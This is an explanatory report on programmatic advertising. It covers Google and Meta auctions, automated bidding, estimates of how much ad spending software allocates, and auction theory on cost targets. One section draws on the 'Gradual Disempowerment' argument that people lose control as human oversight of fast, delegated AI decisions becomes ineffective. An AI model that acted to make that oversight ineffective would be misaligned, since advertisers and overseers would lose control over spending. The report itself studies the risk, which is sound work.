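# Programmatic advertising as a case of machine-allocated spending

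## How automated ad buying works and who decides what

Programmatic advertising is advertising that companies buy and deliver through software. It includes the text ads above search results, the shoe ad between two photographs on Instagram and the banner beside a newspaper article. In most of these cases, an auction held while the page loads determines which ad appears. Advertisers usually bid on a single impression, meaning one showing of one ad to one person.

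An advertiser with a modest budget may enter millions of these auctions in a month, far too many for employees to review one by one, so people set prices, rules or goals in advance and software handles each auction. How much the software decides varies a great deal. The word "programmatic" describes only how the purchase happens, not who chose the bid or the audience. Machine-allocated spending is a narrower term for spending in which software, not a person, decides what each sum buys, within a goal and budget that people set. Those people have goal-level control, which means they state an objective and some limits and leave the individual decisions to the system.

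### An ad on a platform's own service

Google and Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) sell ad space on their own services and run the auctions themselves. Google's *The ad auction*, a help page for advertisers, uses the example of a man searching for "pizza delivery". Google's system finds every ad whose keywords (the search terms an advertiser bids on) match the phrase closely enough. It drops ads that cannot run, such as those aimed at another country. It then uses a score called Ad Rank to remove ads below a minimum and order the rest on the page. Google repeats the process for the next pizza search, and the results may differ.

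According to Google, Ad Rank depends on the advertiser's bid and five other factors: the quality of the ad and the page it leads to, the expected effect of extras such as a phone number, minimum thresholds, the context of the search (wording, place, device and time) and how close the competition is. The advertiser chooses its bid and can write a better ad, but Google works out everything else.

The price depends on the ranking. Google's *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)* explains that an advertiser pays the least that would still clear the threshold and beat the ad immediately below. In Google's example, five advertisers have Ad Ranks of 80, 50, 30, 10 and 5, and an ad needs 40 to appear above the results. The two highest-ranked ads qualify, so the first advertiser pays just enough to beat 50 and the second pays just enough to beat the minimum of 40. The ads with 30 and 10 appear beneath the results,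 where the minimum is 8, and the ad with 5 does not appear.

A simplified formula shows how Ad Rank affects the price of a click. Suppose Ad Rank were just the bid multiplied by a quality score. An advertiser that bids $4 with a quality score of 20 would have an Ad Rank of 80 and place above one that bids $5 with a score of 10, whose Ad Rank would be 50. The first advertiser needs just over $2.50 to stay above 50, so it pays $2.51 a click. The second needs just over $4 to clear the minimum Ad Rank of 40, so it pays $4.01. The first advertiser gets the better position and pays less per click, even though it bid less. Google's real formula includes other factors. For example, when the gap between two ads is wide, the higher one may pay extra "for the benefit of the increased certainty of winning". Advertisers can't see their rivals' scores, so they can't check the calculation.

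Meta's auction has no search to start from, so predictions about the person matter more. According to Instagram, the system first collects the ads whose chosen audience includes the viewer. It then scores each ad on three inputs: the bid, an estimate of how likely the viewer is to take the action the advertiser wants, and a measure of the ad's quality. The ad with the highest score wins. For example, suppose a shoe shop bids $30 for a purchase, an insurer bids $60, and their ads are of equal quality. If Meta's models estimate the chance of a purchase at 1% for the shoes and 0.2% for the insurance, the impression is worth 30 cents to the shop and 12 cents to the insurer, so the shop wins despite bidding half as much. The models draw on the person's activity both on and off Meta's services. Instagram adds that the company may make further adjustments that affect outcomes and prices.

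The person clicks, goes to the shop's site and buys a pair of shoes. A small piece of code on the site reports the purchase to Meta, which matches it to the earlier click and records a conversion, meaning an action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase or a sign-up. An attribution rule credits the conversion to ads the buyer saw or clicked, whether or not they caused it, so someone who had already decided on the shoes counts as much as someone who had never heard of the shop. The conversions that would not have happened without the ad are its incrementality, and the best way to measure that is a randomized experiment in which some people see the ad and others don't. The ordinary record contains no such comparison, but it is still fed back into the models and shapes their next predictions.

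### An ad on the open web

On the open web, which consists of independent sites and apps whose owners sell ad space through exchanges, at least three pieces of software sit between advertiser and reader. The publisher's ad server fills each space on the page, the exchange runs the auction, and the buying platform, or demand-side platform (DSP), bids on behalf of advertisers.

Real-time bidding begins when a reader opens an article and the page calls the publisher's ad server. The server checks whether any ad the publisher sold directly, by contract, has a claim on the space, and offers the space to an exchange. The exchange sends a request to many buying platforms at once. The request describes the page, the size of the space, the device and the rough location, and often includes an identifier for the reader. Each platform searches its advertisers' campaigns for those that fit, calculates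 a bid and replies, typically within about a tenth of a second. The winning ad loads, and the intermediary firms take their fees.

If the reader later buys something, the buying platform has to connect the purchase on a shop's site with an ad impression on a newspaper's site. This is harder than connecting two events on one's own service, and it depends on cookies or other identifiers that follow a person from site to site. The advertiser also risks having its ad appear beside an article that nobody at the company has read, which is barely a risk on a search page. The industry uses the term "brand safety" for keeping ads away from content that could harm the advertiser's reputation.

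One company can hold more than one of the three roles. AdExchanger's *Google Switches To First-Price Auction* describes Google Ad Manager as both an exchange and a publisher's ad server. Google also runs a large buying platform, Display & Video 360.

### Second-price and first-price auctions

Say a shoe shop, an airline and a bank all want the same impression. It is worth $7 to the shop, $5 to the airline and $3 to the bank. (These are prices per thousand impressions, the usual unit for display ads, so $7 means seven-tenths of a cent for one showing.)

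In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid what the impression is worth to them, the shop wins with a bid of $7, pays $5 and comes out $2 ahead. It cannot do better with any other bid. A bid of $6 gives the same result, while a bid of $4 loses to the airline and misses the $2 gain. A bid of $9 changes the result only if a rival bids between $7 and $9, and then the shop pays more than the impression is worth to it. The shop can therefore bid what the impression is worth to it without considering its rivals' bids. The seller may also set a reserve price, below which it will not sell. With a reserve of $6, the shop would pay $6.

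In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. If a shop values an impression at $7 and bids $7, it gains nothing by winning. If an airline is bidding about $5, a bid of $5.10 would win and leave the shop $1.90 ahead, while $4.90 would lose. The right bid therefore depends on the airline's bid, which the shop doesn't know and which changes from one impression to the next. Buying platforms handle this with bid shading, software that estimates the lowest bid likely to win. People at an advertiser can work out once what a customer is worth, but they can't forecast rivals' bids millions of times a day, so the pricing rule alone can shift the choice of bid from people to software.

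The open web switched from second-price to first-price auctions within a few years. Other exchanges began to test or adopt first-price auctions in 2017, AdExchanger reported, and Google was the last major one to follow. Until then, its exchange had run a second-price auction among real-time bidders (Bigler, 2019, *An update on first price auctions for Google Ad Manager*). The last few percent of exchange traffic had moved over by December, according to Google's release notes (Google, 2019). Shading takes back much of the increase from $5 to $7 that publishers would otherwise collect on the figures above. Google's own tests found a neutral to positive effect on publishers' total revenue (Bigler, 2019, *Rolling out first price auctions to Google Ad Manager partners*).

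Google Ad Manager's move to first-price auctions covered the open web but not Google Search or YouTube, according to MarTech's *Google Ad Manager adopting first price auctions for programmatic display, video*. Search pricing still resembles the second-price rule, in that an advertiser pays the minimum needed to beat the next ad down. But when several positions are for sale, bidding what an ad is worth to the advertiser is not always the best strategy, because a lower bid may win a slightly worse position at a much lower price.

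### Who makes each decision

Programmatic advertising can work without machine-allocated spending. A pizzeria with $3,000 a month to spend on ads could offer $2 a click for "pizza delivery" and $1.50 for "pizza near me". Software would enter the auctions and pay the bills, but the owner would have set the most the pizzeria would ordinarily pay for each kind of click.

The owner could instead hand over the bidding to software, which sets the bid in each auction to pursue the advertiser's goal. This is called automated bidding, or autobidding in the research literature. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by researchers at Google, describes an agent that converts a goal and some constraints into a bid for each query, using predictions of how each impression will perform. The agent may belong to the ad platform or to an outside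 firm. One common goal is a target cost per acquisition (CPA), the average cost per conversion. Another is a target return on ad spend (ROAS), the sales value per dollar spent.

A target CPA applies to the average cost of an order. A pizzeria that sets a target of $8 lets the software spend $20 on some orders but asks it to keep the average at $8 or less. The software decides which orders are worth $20.

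Automated bidding saves the owner time, and it also uses signals that no one can use when bidding by hand. *Setting Smarter Search Bids*, Google's promotional page for its automated bidding, gives the example of a mortgage lender whose ads convert 20% less often on phones than on computers. The lender cuts its phone bids by 20% and so bids too little in the mornings, when people look up loans on their phones before work. A diligent employee might catch that mistake, because Google lets people adjust bids for device, location, time of day and past visitors. But Google reserves other signals for its own software, including the browser, the operating system, the language setting and the exact words of the search. The page includes no experiment showing how much better the automated bids perform.

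Meta has gone further in making this the norm. Jon Loomer (2025), who advises on Meta ads, describes bidding there as happening in the background, with minimum or maximum bids and cost goals available to advertisers who want more control. Facebook's *Bidding*, a guide for developers, lists what an advertiser can specify, including the goal, the bid strategy, the budget, its pacing and the event that triggers a charge. That event can differ from the goal. A shop may ask for purchases but pay by the impression, so it bears the loss if the impressions don't lead to sales. Advertisers can also let the system divide a campaign's budget among its groups of ads.

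In an end-to-end campaign, the platform chooses the audience, placement, bid and budget split, and may also make the ad. Google's version is Performance Max and Meta's is Advantage+. The pizzeria supplies its $3,000, a goal, some photographs and a few lines of text. The platform's software then determines whether a given dollar goes to a search ad or a video, and who sees it.

| Decision | Manual buying | Automated bidding | End-to-end campaign |
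|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | Person | Person | Person |
| Split between companies (Google, Meta, others) | Person | Person | Person |
| Split between one company's channels (such as search and video) | Person | Usually person | Software |
| Goal | Person | Person, as a target the software can pursue | Person, as a target the software can pursue |
| Bid in each auction | Person, by keyword, site or audience | Software | Software |
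| Audience | Person | Person sets the bounds; bids decide who within them sees the ad | Software, with hints and some limits from the person |
| Placement | Person | Person sets the bounds; bids decide where within them the ad runs | Software, with some exclusions from the person |
| The ad itself | Person | Usually person | Person supplies material; software combines it and may make more |

Real campaigns don't always fit neatly into these columns. Meta combines even a manual bid with its own estimate of who is likely to act, so software partly determines the audience in every column. Automated bidding also affects the audience and placement rows, because bidding almost nothing for a group of people keeps the ad from them about as reliably as explicitly excluding them. An advertiser can also mix the columns, for example by running a hand-built search campaign alongside an end-to-end one.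 In every column, though, people make the decisions at the top of the table, which are how much to spend, with which company and for what purpose.

### From keyword auctions to whole campaigns

Ad buying decisions passed from people to computers over a little more than two decades. In 1998 the search company GoTo.com began to auction places in its results for each keyword, and in 2002 Google adopted a keyword auction in which advertisers paid per click. People set the bids in these auctions. Ad exchanges appeared in the mid-2000s, and by about 2009 real-time bidding let buyers bid separately on each impression, which in practice required a computer to set the bids.

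Google's search advertisers began using auction-time bidding on a large scale in about 2016, under the name Smart Bidding. Before that, both people and software tended to revise bids a few times a day at most. By Google's count, more than 80% of its advertisers used some form of automated bidding by spring 2021, though that figure doesn't measure the share of spending. Google opened Performance Max to all advertisers late that year, and Meta followed with Advantage+ shopping campaigns in 2022. Advertisers using these products delegate the campaign to software, rather than only the bids.

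### Why the market interests people who study AI and the economy

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI never suddenly seizes control. In the paper's account, competition drives this loss because firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind firms that delegate, and oversight becomes ineffective anyway once decisions are too fast, numerous and complex to follow. The paper also argues that the whole can drift away from what people want even when each system does exactly what its local goal specifies. It proposes several measures of how far this process has gone, including "the scale of unsupervised AI spending".

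They list product recommendation, trading and logistics as choices that people have already delegated to algorithms, and they judge the total to be small. Advertising is not on their list, but ad buying fits the description well. Software makes the decisions faster than any person can follow, and each decision has a price in dollars.

Programmatic advertising is an imperfect example of machine-allocated spending for two reasons. First, "unsupervised" is too strong a word, because the advertiser sets the budget, reads the reports and can stop the campaign at any time, even if they never examine individual purchases. Second, the software belongs to companies such as Google and Meta, whose staff design it and whose shareholders profit from it, so influence that advertisers lose may pass to other people rather than to AI.

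The wider hypothesis has critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) groups Kulveit and colleagues with other writers who assume uninterrupted technical progress and a gradual loss of human power. Ad buying can be studied without that assumption, because advertisers have already delegated it to machines and the spending appears in company accounts.

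## Market statistics on how much spending is left to machines

Advertising statistics usually sort sales by medium, company or method of purchase. Machine-allocated spending spans these categories, so estimating its size requires combining several figures and making assumptions. The result depends heavily on what each figure includes.

### Total advertising and its digital share

WPP Media, which buys ad space for large advertisers, forecasts that worldwide advertising revenue will grow 8.9% in 2026, to about $1.3 trillion (*This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast*, 2026). This total excludes US political advertising. Including it raises the forecast for US growth in 2026, an election year, from 11.9% to 13.9%, according to MediaNews4U (2026).

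Dentsu, another large advertising group, expects only $1.039 trillion for the same year, according to MediaPost's *Dentsu Revises 2026 Downward, Cites Macroeconomics, 'Algorithmic Era'*. The gap of about $260 billion is larger than Meta's annual ad revenue. The two firms likely disagree about what counts as advertising. Changing economic conditions probably explain little of the gap, since WPP Media raised its own growth forecast by less than two percentage points between December and June.

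The digital share is hard to determine because WPP Media's largest category, "content-driven" advertising ($720.2 billion), combines social networks and streaming with traditional television and radio. A rough estimate can be made from WPP Media's list of the biggest sellers, which gives Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Amazon 57.6% of "the market". The three take about $750 billion if that means the whole world, or about $600 billion if it excludes China, which makes up roughly 20% of the total. The lower figure is the more cautious one to use.

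Advertising spending in China is about $260 billion. Axios' *Ad market reaches its highest share of GDP* lists the internet companies ByteDance, Alibaba, PDD, Tencent, JD and Kuaishou among the world's ten largest sellers of advertising. If four-fifths of Chinese advertising is digital, that part and the three American companies together account for about $800 billion, or 62% of the world total. This excludes Microsoft, TikTok outside China, streaming television and all independent websites. For the digital share to reach 75%, a little over a third of the $440 billion spent outside China with other sellers would have to be digital, which seems modest. The estimates below therefore use 75%, or about $975 billion.

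Concentration is also rising quickly. The three American companies held 43.8% five years ago, Axios reports. They sell most of their ads through their own auctions and offer their own bidding software. When a company moves its budget from a local newspaper to Google or Meta, software will likely control more of its spending, even if nobody at the company decided to automate anything.

### What "programmatic" counts

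The most familiar statistics on automation in advertising are about programmatic buying. In *Programmatic Advertising Forecast and Trends H1 2026*, a report for the research firm EMARKETER, Wurmser (2026) put US programmatic spending for the year at more than $200 billion. Dentsu expects all US advertising spending to come to $415 billion, so programmatic buying would be about half of it, though the two firms' figures are not exactly comparable.

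EMARKETER (2026) defines programmatic display ads broadly, as those that companies trade or fulfill "via automation", including everything from a publisher's own application programming interface (API) to real-time bidding. An API is a set of commands through which one company's software can send requests to another's. If an employee at a car maker picks a news site, chooses the dates and accepts the listed price, and a program then sends the order through the site's API, the purchase could count as programmatic even though the employee made all the choices.

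The definition is also narrow. It covers display ads, such as banners, videos and the ads in a social network's feed, but not the text ads on a search page. The figures therefore omit money that Google's software spends on search ads without human involvement, even though search is where Google's automated bidding took hold.

One of EMARKETER's forecasts is narrower still and includes only ads traded on independent exchanges. It excludes "walled gardens", the industry's name for platforms such as Facebook that sell their own ad space with their own tools. Anyone who quotes a programmatic total without saying whether it includes social networks may be very far off.

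The programmatic share of spending, like the total, depends on what is counted. Programmatic buying made up 51.7% of worldwide display spending in 2014 and should reach 90.0% in 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Programmatic is driving growth in worldwide display ad spending* (2025). In 2025 it grew by nearly $50 billion, while all other display advertising grew by $1.63 billion. EMARKETER makes programmatic forecasts for only six countries (Canada, China, France, Germany, the UK and the US), so the worldwide percentage presumably rests mostly on those. The consultancy Madison & Wall puts the programmatic share of open-web revenue at 74% for 2026, as Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2025) reported, and expects programmatic spending to grow by only 4.4%. Both percentages can be right, because most of the growth in advertising is on the big platforms rather than the open web.

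Even a perfect count of programmatic spending would not measure how much of it machines allocate. Wurmser notes that most US programmatic spending goes through direct deals. In a direct deal, as the term is usually used, a buyer and a publisher agree on terms beforehand, and software then handles delivery. A person may have chosen the publisher, the price and the number of impressions. But some of these deals let the buyer's software accept or refuse each impression, so not all of them should be counted as human decisions.

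### Two different figures of 80%

The use of automated bidding is a much closer measure of how much spending is left to machines, because the bids determine which impressions the money buys. People most often quote a figure of "more than 80%" for it, which has at least two versions with different origins.

Google's figure for the share of advertisers using automated bidding comes from internal worldwide data for March 16 to April 12, 2021, so it is more than five years old and describes four weeks at one company. It also covers every kind of automated bidding, not just Smart Bidding.

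The bigger problem is that advertisers differ enormously in size, so the share of advertisers using automated bidding can be very different from the share of spending it controls. Say ten companies spend $100,000 between them. Nine small ones spend $1,000 each and use automated bidding, while one large company spends $91,000 and sets its bids by hand. Then 90% of advertisers use automated bidding, but it controls 9% of the money. If only the large company used it, 10% of advertisers would account for 91% of the money. Large advertisers have more conversions for the software to learn from, which is a reason to suspect that the share of spending is at least as high as the share of advertisers, but they also have the staff to bid by hand. Google's number doesn't show which share is higher, or whether an advertiser that "uses" automated bidding does so for one campaign or for all of them.

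The other version appears in auction theory. Deng, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World*, write that autobidding contributes "more than 80% of total online advertising traffic". Four of the five authors worked at Google Research, but they cite an outside source for the figure, Shelagh Dolan's 2020 EMARKETER article "US Programmatic Digital Display Ad Spending Will Grow Despite Pandemic-Related Recession".

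Judging by its title, the article is about programmatic spending on display ads in the United States, while the sentence in the paper is about automated bidding and covers traffic across all online advertising. EMARKETER's estimate of the programmatic share of US display spending was most likely misread as a claim about autobidding. A programmatic share above 80% in 2020 would fit well with a worldwide share that passed half in 2014 and is now close to 90%.

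The two figures happen to be about the same size, but they don't corroborate each other, because one is a share of Google's advertisers and the other is probably a share of American display spending. Neither is a current measurement of how much money automated bidding controls. The paper's theorems hold whatever the real share of automated bidding is.

### End-to-end campaigns at Meta and Google

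Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said in July 2026 that the company's "AI-powered Advantage+ end-to-end solutions" had reached an annual revenue run rate of more than $75 billion (Meta, *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, 2026). A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so a product that brings in $10 billion in a quarter has a run rate of $40 billion, whether or not it goes on to earn that much.

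Meta (2026) reported total revenue of $60.8 billion for the same quarter, or $243 billion annualized. The $75 billion run rate is about 31% of that total, and just under 32% if only advertising revenue, $59.4 billion for the quarter, is counted. Nearly a third of Meta's revenue therefore comes from campaigns in which its own software makes most of the decisions. Total revenue was $64.6 billion in the third quarter (Meta, 2026), but using that figure with the July run rate would mix two periods and understate the share.

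The run rate has climbed from over $60 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to over $75 billion, PPC Land (2026) noted, which is growth of 25% in three quarters. Most of that increase reflects the growth of Meta's business as a whole. Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $51.2 billion, so $60 billion was about 29% of the annualized total, and the share has risen by only one or two percentage points since. The comparison is loose because both run rates are minimums. The two figures are also worded differently. The 2025 figure covered Meta's end-to-end AI ad products "including the Advantage+ suite", as Marketing Dive reported, and may have included more than the 2026 figure does.

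It is also unclear which campaigns count as end-to-end. Advertisers can automate the choice of audience, the placement or the budget split separately, and Meta sells tools for each under the Advantage+ name. On the July call, Li gave the example of Underneat, an Indian clothing brand that had set up every campaign by hand before adopting an Advantage+ sales campaign along with all three tools. An advertiser that turned on only one tool would be harder to classify, and whether such advertisers are counted could change the total by billions of dollars.

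Meta's software normally also does the bidding for the other two-thirds of the company's revenue, even if advertisers picked an audience or a placement themselves. If software that sets the bid is enough to make spending machine-allocated, then most of Meta's $237 billion in annualized ad revenue qualifies, and the 31% covers only the spending that advertisers delegate most fully.

A matching figure for Google's Performance Max would be very useful, because Google sells more advertising than Meta. Alphabet's accounts don't provide one, because they divide advertising revenue by where the ads run, such as search or YouTube, and a Performance Max campaign spreads one budget over all of these places. Agencies can fill a little of the gap with data on their own clients. The American agency Tinuiti, for instance, regularly publishes the share of its retail clients' Google shopping budgets that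 goes to Performance Max. This share is helpful for following a trend, but multiplying it by all of Google's revenue would give a number that is far too high, because retailers adopted Performance Max most eagerly for shopping ads.

### A low and a high estimate

The lowest defensible estimate of end-to-end spending counts only what a company has itself described that way, which is Meta's $75 billion, or about 6% of the world's advertising spending. The true amount is certainly higher, because this estimate excludes Performance Max and every similar product at Amazon, TikTok and the Chinese platforms.

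How much higher the figure is depends on whether other companies resemble Meta. If Alphabet and Amazon also earned 31% of their ad revenue from end-to-end campaigns, the three together would take in about $185 billion this way. The other two companies' actual shares could be higher or lower. Google started earlier than Meta and its product covers more kinds of ads, but many of its customers still run search campaigns built around keywords they chose themselves.

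The high estimate also counts automated bidding, because software that sets every bid decides what the money buys. It assumes that automated bidding controls 80% of the $975 billion of digital advertising above, which gives $780 billion, or 60% of all advertising. The 80% is an old figure for the share of Google's advertisers who use automated bidding. It stands in for the share of spending because no better figure is available, and it is probably too low for Meta and too high for the parts of the market where direct deals are common.

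| What counts as machine-allocated | Calculation | Amount per year | Share of $1.3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end campaigns that Meta has disclosed (low estimate) | Advantage+ run rate | $75 billion | 6% |
| End-to-end campaigns at Alphabet, Meta and Amazon | 31% of about $600 billion | $185 billion | 14% |
| All automated bidding (high estimate) | 75% digital × 80% automated × $1.3 trillion | $780 billion | 60% |

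The high estimate is ten times the low one, mostly because of how machine-allocated spending is defined. If an advertiser that picks the keywords and leaves only the bids to software is still allocating its own money, a figure near the top of the table is appropriate. The bottom row is appropriate if whoever sets the bid allocates the money. The definition used in this report fits the bottom row better, since the software chooses among millions of possible impressions, even if a person set the limits.

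The remaining uncertainty is large. With Dentsu's smaller total for world advertising, the high estimate falls to about $625 billion. If automated bidding controlled half of digital spending instead of 80%, the high estimate would fall to about $490 billion. These amounts are roughly what sellers receive. Advertisers pay somewhat more because agencies and other intermediaries keep part of the money.

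Even pessimistic estimates of machine-allocated spending are in the hundreds of billions of dollars, unless they exclude automated bidding entirely. The low estimate, which does exclude it, is $75 billion, and that would still be a substantial industry.

### Whether this is the largest case

Ad buying may be the largest existing case of machine-allocated spending, but several other activities could also be. The answer depends more on what counts as "spending" than on the exact numbers, so rough sizes are enough for the comparison.

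Securities trading is far larger than advertising if every purchase counts as spending. Investors trade several hundred billion dollars' worth of American shares on an ordinary day, and algorithms place most of the orders. A week of this trading exceeds the high estimate for a year of advertising. But much of it reuses the same money. If a trading firm buys $1 million of shares, sells them a minute later and does this a hundred times in a day, it makes $100 million of purchases but still has about $1 million at the end of the day. It has spent only its fees and any losses, whereas an advertiser that buys $1 million of impressions has spent the full amount because it can't resell them.

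Index funds hold well over $10 trillion, but this too is mostly not spending in the ordinary sense, because investors exchange cash for shares they continue to own. Index funds are also a weak example of a machine making decisions. An index provider publishes a list of companies and their weights, and the fund buys accordingly. The software has to trade cheaply, but it doesn't have to judge whether any company is worth buying.

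Automated stock replenishment is a more serious rival to programmatic advertising. Supermarkets and other large retailers use software that forecasts demand and reorders goods before shelves are empty, which is spending in the ordinary sense. Walmart's cost of sales alone is more than $500 billion a year. Retail sales worldwide are roughly $30 trillion, so the goods may cost retailers about $20 trillion. Software would need to decide on only 4% of those purchases to match the high estimate for advertising.

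One possible reply is that a shop intends to resell what it buys, so its stock is more like a trader's shares than an ad. This is consistent, but it stretches the exclusion a long way, and most people would say that a supermarket spends money on milk. The better reply is that bidding software has more discretion than replenishment software. A human buyer has usually chosen the milk, the dairy and the price before replenishment software determines how many cartons to order and when. Bidding software chooses among different people, pages and moments, and also sets the price. This difference is real, but it does not justify putting replenishment at zero.

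Electricity is harder to dismiss, because consumers use it up at once. In much of the United States and Europe, software selects which power stations will run by accepting the cheapest set of offers that meets demand and keeps the grid stable. The world generates roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours a year. At an illustrative wholesale price of $60 per megawatt-hour, this would be worth $1.8 trillion, and software would have to allocate about 43% of it to equal the high estimate for advertising, or about 4% to equal the low one. However, much of the world's power comes from utilities that own their plants or from long-term contracts that people negotiated, so the software may decide which plants run without deciding who gets paid what. Dispatch software also works on a more closely specified problem than ad software does, because it receives the generators' offers and a demand forecast, while ad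 software has to predict who will buy a product.

Advertising is the largest case of machine-allocated spending only if trades and investments do not count as spending, automated bidding counts as allocation, and stock replenishment and electricity dispatch are either smaller than they look or leave the software too little discretion to qualify. On the low estimate, advertising would probably be smaller than both. It is safer to call ad buying one of the largest cases, and perhaps the largest in which software pursues a goal set by someone else by choosing both what to buy and how much to pay.

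## What auction theory says about stating a goal to a bidding algorithm

Auction theorists have worked out how software should bid to meet an advertiser's cost target, and what can happen when competing advertisers all use such software. They have also explained how software can meet a target exactly and still lose the advertiser money. Much of the work comes from researchers at Google, and nearly all of it is mathematics rather than observation.

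### The bidding formula

*Autobidding with Constraints* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta, 2019) set out what became the standard model. An advertiser wants as many conversions as possible and sets a budget, B, and a target CPA, T. For each impression, the software estimates q, the chance that showing the ad leads to a conversion. An impression with a q of 0.02 counts as a fiftieth of a conversion.

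Suppose the software knew the price, p, of every impression in advance. It would maximize expected conversions while keeping the total cost at or below both B and T times the expected conversions. Each of these limits has a shadow price, the number of extra conversions the advertiser would gain if the limit were a dollar looser. The shadow price is λ (lambda) for the cost target and μ (mu) for the budget. A limit that doesn't affect what the software buys has a shadow price of zero.

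Buying an impression adds q conversions. It also uses up p dollars of the budget, which could have bought μp conversions elsewhere. Its effect on the cost target is more complicated, because the purchase adds p dollars of cost but also makes room for Tq dollars of spending, since every expected conversion entitles the software to spend another T. The impression is worth buying if

q + λTq ≥ λp + μp

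and solving for p gives the highest price worth paying, which is the optimal bid:

**bid = q(1 + λT) / (λ + μ)**

In practice the software doesn't have the prices in advance, but it doesn't need them in a second-price auction. If it bids this amount every time, it wins the impressions that cost less and loses the ones that cost more, which is the same selection it would make if it had the prices. The same holds in any truthful auction, meaning one in which a buyer who wants profit does best by bidding what the item is worth. Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) also prove that the formula is not reliably optimal in an auction that isn't truthful.

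If only the budget matters, λ is zero and the bid is q/μ. If only the cost target matters, μ is zero and the bid is q(T + 1/λ). In the second case, the software always bids more than T per expected conversion because, as in the pizzeria example, only the average cost per conversion has to meet the target.

The software still has to find λ and μ, which depend on auctions that haven't happened yet. The 2024 survey by Aggarwal and colleagues describes methods that adjust them after each auction. If spending runs ahead of the budget, for example, μ goes up and the next bids go down. When conditions stay stable, the shortfall compared with perfect foresight grows with the square root of the number of auctions, so a hundred times as many auctions means about ten times the shortfall. Newer systems use machine learning to make the adjustments but keep the model. *PRO-Bid* (2026) trains software to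 choose the multiplier that turns predicted value into a bid, and *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (2026) also reduces the problem to tuning a few such parameters.

### Average cost and marginal cost

Suppose a shop sets a target CPA of $20 and a budget large enough that it never limits spending. A conversion is worth $30 to the shop. It can buy 100 conversions at $10 each, 50 at $20 and 50 at $40.

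| Software buys conversions costing up to | Conversions | Total cost | Average cost | Shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 100 | $1,000 | $10.00 | $2,000 |
| $20 | 150 | $2,000 | $13.33 | $2,500 |
| $40 | 200 | $4,000 | $20.00 | $2,000 |

The software buys all 200, because the average is then exactly $20 and no other choice gives more conversions. The formula leads to the same result. A conversion at $40 is $20 over the target, so each dollar of leeway buys a twentieth of one, and λ is 0.05. The bid per expected conversion is then $20 + 1/0.05, or $40. (Strictly, it has to be a cent more to win.)

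The shop paid $2,000 for the last 50 conversions, which were worth $1,500, so it would have earned $500 more by stopping at 150. Its report shows 200 conversions at an average of $20 each, as the shop requested, and the average hides the loss on the last 50.

The shop could avoid the loss by setting a target of $13.33 or a budget of $2,000, either of which would stop the software at 150 conversions. It could also set a maximum for each conversion instead of an average. With a maximum of $30, it would buy the conversions at $10 and $20 and refuse those at $40. In *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions*, Badanidiyuru (2026) distinguishes advertisers that set a target CPA from "max-CPA" bidders, which maximize the value of their conversions minus what they pay.

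An advertiser can easily make the mistake of entering what a conversion is worth as the target. If the shop entered $30 and the market had plenty of conversions costing more than $40, the software would keep buying until the average cost reached $30. The shop would then have many more customers but make no profit.

A shop can work out the marginal cost by comparing two targets under similar conditions, which it can't do if it only ever uses one. Raising the target from $13.33 to $20 brings 50 more conversions for $2,000 more, or $40 each.

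In a first-price auction, the outcome depends on how well the software shades its bids. If it bids $20 for every expected conversion, the shop wins 150 and pays $20 for each, including those it could have won for $10. The shop loses money on none of them, but its profit is only $1,500. If the software could predict the lowest winning bid perfectly, the shop would pay $10, $20 and $40 as before, and would again buy the last 50 conversions.

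A profit-seeking company may still set an average target for at least two reasons. The 2024 survey by Aggarwal and colleagues mentions an informal explanation, in which management gives the marketing department a goal that is easy to check, and the department pursues volume within it. Many companies also find it difficult to put a dollar value on a conversion.

### When every advertiser uses a target

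Cheap conversions can also pay for expensive ones at another advertiser's expense. Imagine a hotel and a florist that both use automated bidding in second-price auctions. Searches for the hotel's name are worth $100 to the hotel and nothing to the florist. Searches for "wedding flowers" are worth $99 to the florist and $1 to the hotel. (Here "worth" means the most an advertiser's target would let it pay for that traffic alone.)

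Nobody competes for the hotel's name, so the hotel gets those searches free and can spend $100 elsewhere while still meeting its target. Its software outbids the florist for "wedding flowers" at a price of $99. The hotel has paid $99 for traffic worth $101, which meets its target. The florist's software can't win the flower searches, because it would have to pay more than the $99 they are worth to the florist. The total value is $101, but it would be $199 if the florist had those searches.

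The price of anarchy is the best possible total value divided by the total value in the worst equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no advertiser's software can do better by changing only its own bids. Aggarwal and colleagues proved in 2019 that this ratio is at most 2 in truthful auctions, so every equilibrium yields at least half of the best possible value. The hotel and the florist are close to the worst case. If both wanted profit instead, the hotel would bid $1 for the flower searches and lose them, and the total value would be as high as possible.

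The proof is short when each auction sells one ad position. If the advertiser that values an impression most wins it, the impression yields its highest possible value. If another advertiser wins, it pays at least the first advertiser's bid, which is at least the impression's value to the first advertiser. Either the value or the payment is therefore at least the highest possible value for each impression, so total value plus total payments is at least the optimum. Because the targets keep total payments at or below total value, total value is at least half the optimum.

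"Value" in this theorem means only each advertiser's conversions, valued at its target and capped at its budget. It excludes advertisers' profits and any value the ads have for the people who see them.

Later work extended the result to other kinds of auctions:

| Auction | Bidders | Share of the best total value that is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | All want profit | 100% |
| Second-price | All use targets | 50% |
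| First-price | All want profit | about 86% |
| First-price | All use targets | 50% |
| First-price | Some of each | about 46% |
| First-price | All use targets and scale every bid by one multiplier | 100% |
| Randomized, truthful | Two, both with targets | about 53% |

The first-price figures of 50% and 46% come from the 2022 paper by Deng and colleagues. The open web's move to first-price auctions doesn't remove the problem because of bid shading, which means bidding less than an ad is worth when a lower bid could still win. If the hotel's software had to bid in proportion to value everywhere, it would pay $100 for searches on the hotel's name and have nothing left for flower searches. With shading, it bids almost nothing for the hotel's name and uses the savings to bid against the florist for flower searches.

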